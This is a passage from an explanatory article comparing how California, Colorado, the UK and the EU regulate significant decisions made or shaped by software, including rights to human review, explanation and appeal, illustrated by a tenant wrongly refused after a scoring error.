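California's rules also apply from 1 January 2027, but to fewer systems. They cover software that makes a significant decision without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

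An employee who merely signs what the software proposes doesn't meet California's standard. If the employee does more and meets it, California's rules don't apply, whereas in Colorado the company may still owe the applicant an explanation and a review. California therefore gives companies a good reason to have a capable person make the decision, but leaves the applicant without these rights if that person gets it wrong. In Colorado the applicant can challenge a mistake even if the employee was careful, but the company gains less from that care. Records showing that the employee reached her own view can still help the company by rebutting the presumption of material influence.

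California also leaves out smaller businesses. Its rules cover a company only if it has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's act applies to companies of any size and to non-profits.

Before collecting the data, a covered California business must explain how the software works, what role a person plays in the decision, and how it would decide about an applicant who opted out. It must also either let people opt out or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Some uses are exempt from this second requirement. For example, an employer doesn't have to offer either option if it uses the software solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful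 discrimination.

Many businesses will probably choose to offer an appeal rather than an opt-out. An opt-out requires a second process for everyone who wants it, including people the software would have accepted, while an appeal involves only people who were refused and complain. An applicant might prefer the opt-out because it can prevent a wrong refusal while the flat is still available, but she would have to distrust the software before it had made a mistake.

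California's right to information is stronger than Colorado's in that a person can ask for the specific output and learn how the software processed her data to produce it. But California's rules cover only decisions to provide or deny a service, so an unusually high deposit is less likely to fall under them than under Colorado's.

### The UK's safeguards after the decision

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK's version of the GDPR. Companies there used to need one of a few specific grounds to make a significant decision by software alone, as companies in the EU still do under Article 22. Since February 2026, UK companies have been able to make most such decisions on ordinary data protection grounds if they provide safeguards. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health data.

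The safeguards require a company to tell the person about the decision and let her give her view, have a human intervene and contest the result. They apply when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect and was made with "no meaningful human involvement". When judging whether human involvement was meaningful, the company must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone.

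The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains this kind of involvement in its *Guidance on AI and data protection*. The guidance predates the 2025 act, but its approach still fits the new wording. The ICO says a token check doesn't count, and asks reviewers to weigh the AI's recommendation actively, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

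The UK therefore draws the line in much the same place as California. Unlike the old law, the new one usually allows automation from the start, so people who are wrongly refused depend more on noticing the mistake and contesting it.

### The EU AI Act's exemption and right to explanation

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by their intended use. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, access to public benefits, credit scoring, and risk assessment for life and health insurance. A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk and either performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepares for an assessment. A system that looks for departures must not replace or influence a person's earlier assessment without proper human review.

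Software that turns application forms into a table does a narrow procedural task, and software that translates references before an employee reads them does a preparatory one. But a system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption, so a tool that scores job applicants by their likely performance is high-risk even if its maker describes the scoring as preparatory.

For high-risk systems, the act requires the developer to make human oversight possible and the company using the system to assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse the system's output, and stop it. These duties are more demanding than Colorado's before a decision is made, but they don't give the person affected a right to have her case reviewed.

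She has a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most kinds of listed high-risk system. It applies when a company bases a decision on one and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. An explanation can help her contest the decision, but to have a person reconsider it she must rely on another law, usually the GDPR.

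The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment in force since July 2026 postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. People probably can't make much use of the right to explanation before then, because it depends on the same high-risk classification.

### Decisions the Platform Work Directive reserves for people

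The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Under the directive, software may recommend restricting, suspending or ending a worker's account or contract, but a person must make the decision. The same rule applies to any other decision that does equivalent harm.

The worker is entitled to written reasons by the day such a decision takes effect. She can also ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, compensate her.

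Under the directive, software alone can't suspend a worker's account, even temporarily. Platforms therefore can't suspend first and review afterwards, although that works well for spam accounts. If a courier seems to have lent her account to someone else, an employee has to review the case before the platform suspends it. The delay could put customers at risk, so the platform needs staff who can respond quickly. But an honest courier who was suspended for three days would lose three days' pay.

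### The five regimes compared

The table sets out the main rules. The Colorado and California rules apply from 1 January 2027, and the AI Act's rules apply from 2 December 2027 for most listed uses.

| Law | AI role that triggers the main duty | When a person reviews | Reviewer's powers | Deadlines | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Recommend, prepare or decide, if the output materially influences the outcome | After, on request | Approve, change or override | 30 days for the explanation; none in the statute for the review | Attorney general |
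| California's rules | Decide, or prepare if nobody properly checks | After, on appeal, unless the business offers an opt-out instead | Overturn | 15 business days to act on an opt-out | California Privacy Protection Agency and attorney general |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Decide, or prepare if nobody properly checks | After, on request | Intervene and reconsider | Usually one month to respond | Information Commissioner's Office; courts |
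| EU AI Act | Recommend, prepare or decide, in a listed high-risk use | Oversight during use; no individual right to review | Ignore, override or stop the system | No fixed period for the explanation | National market surveillance authorities |
| Platform Work Directive | Recommend or prepare; software alone may not suspend or dismiss | Before, and again on request | Take the decision, override the system | Reasons by the day it takes effect; two weeks to answer a request | National labour and data protection authorities |

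### One refused tenant in four cities

A large letting company uses software to score applicants from 0 to 100, and its staff almost never accept anyone who scores below 50. One applicant earns 5,000 a month in the local currency, but the software treats this as her annual income and gives her a score of 31. An employee sees the score and refuses her on 5 January 2027 without opening her payslips. A week later, the employee lets the flat to someone else.

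In Denver, the score very probably influenced the decision materially, because the employee saw it and followed it. The company has until 4 February to send its explanation. The applicant can then ask to see her data, correct the income and request a review, and the reviewer has to look at the payslips. The company can refuse the review only if it has evidence that a review would be commercially unreasonable. The statute doesn't require the company to keep the flat empty, so the best she can expect is an offer of a similar one. If the company ignores her, she can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under the act, and the xAI case may prevent him from acting for some time.

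In Los Angeles, California's rules apply because the employee didn't analyse anything beyond the score. If the company offers appeals, the applicant can send her payslips to someone with the power to overturn the refusal. If it offers an opt-out instead, she had to use it before the decision. If the employee had read the payslips and still misjudged her income, the rules wouldn't entitle her to an appeal or an opt-out. A landlord with six flats and the same software would probably fall below all three size thresholds and have no duties to her under these rules, although in Denver he would have the same duties as the large company.

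In Manchester, the refusal probably counts as a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement, so she can explain the mistake, ask for a person to intervene and contest the refusal. Even if the employee's check had been good enough that those safeguards didn't apply, she could use her ordinary data protection rights to see the income figure and have it corrected.

In Berlin, she would rely first on Article 22 of the GDPR. The company almost always refuses people with low scores, so the score itself may be the automated decision, as in OQ's case. If so, the company would need a legal ground for deciding this way and would have to let her contest the result before a person. The AI Act's list includes assessing creditworthiness, which the act's preamble connects to access to housing, though the list doesn't mention private renting. If the software mainly predicts whether tenants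 can pay, someone refused in the same way in 2028 could probably also demand an explanation of the software's role in the decision.
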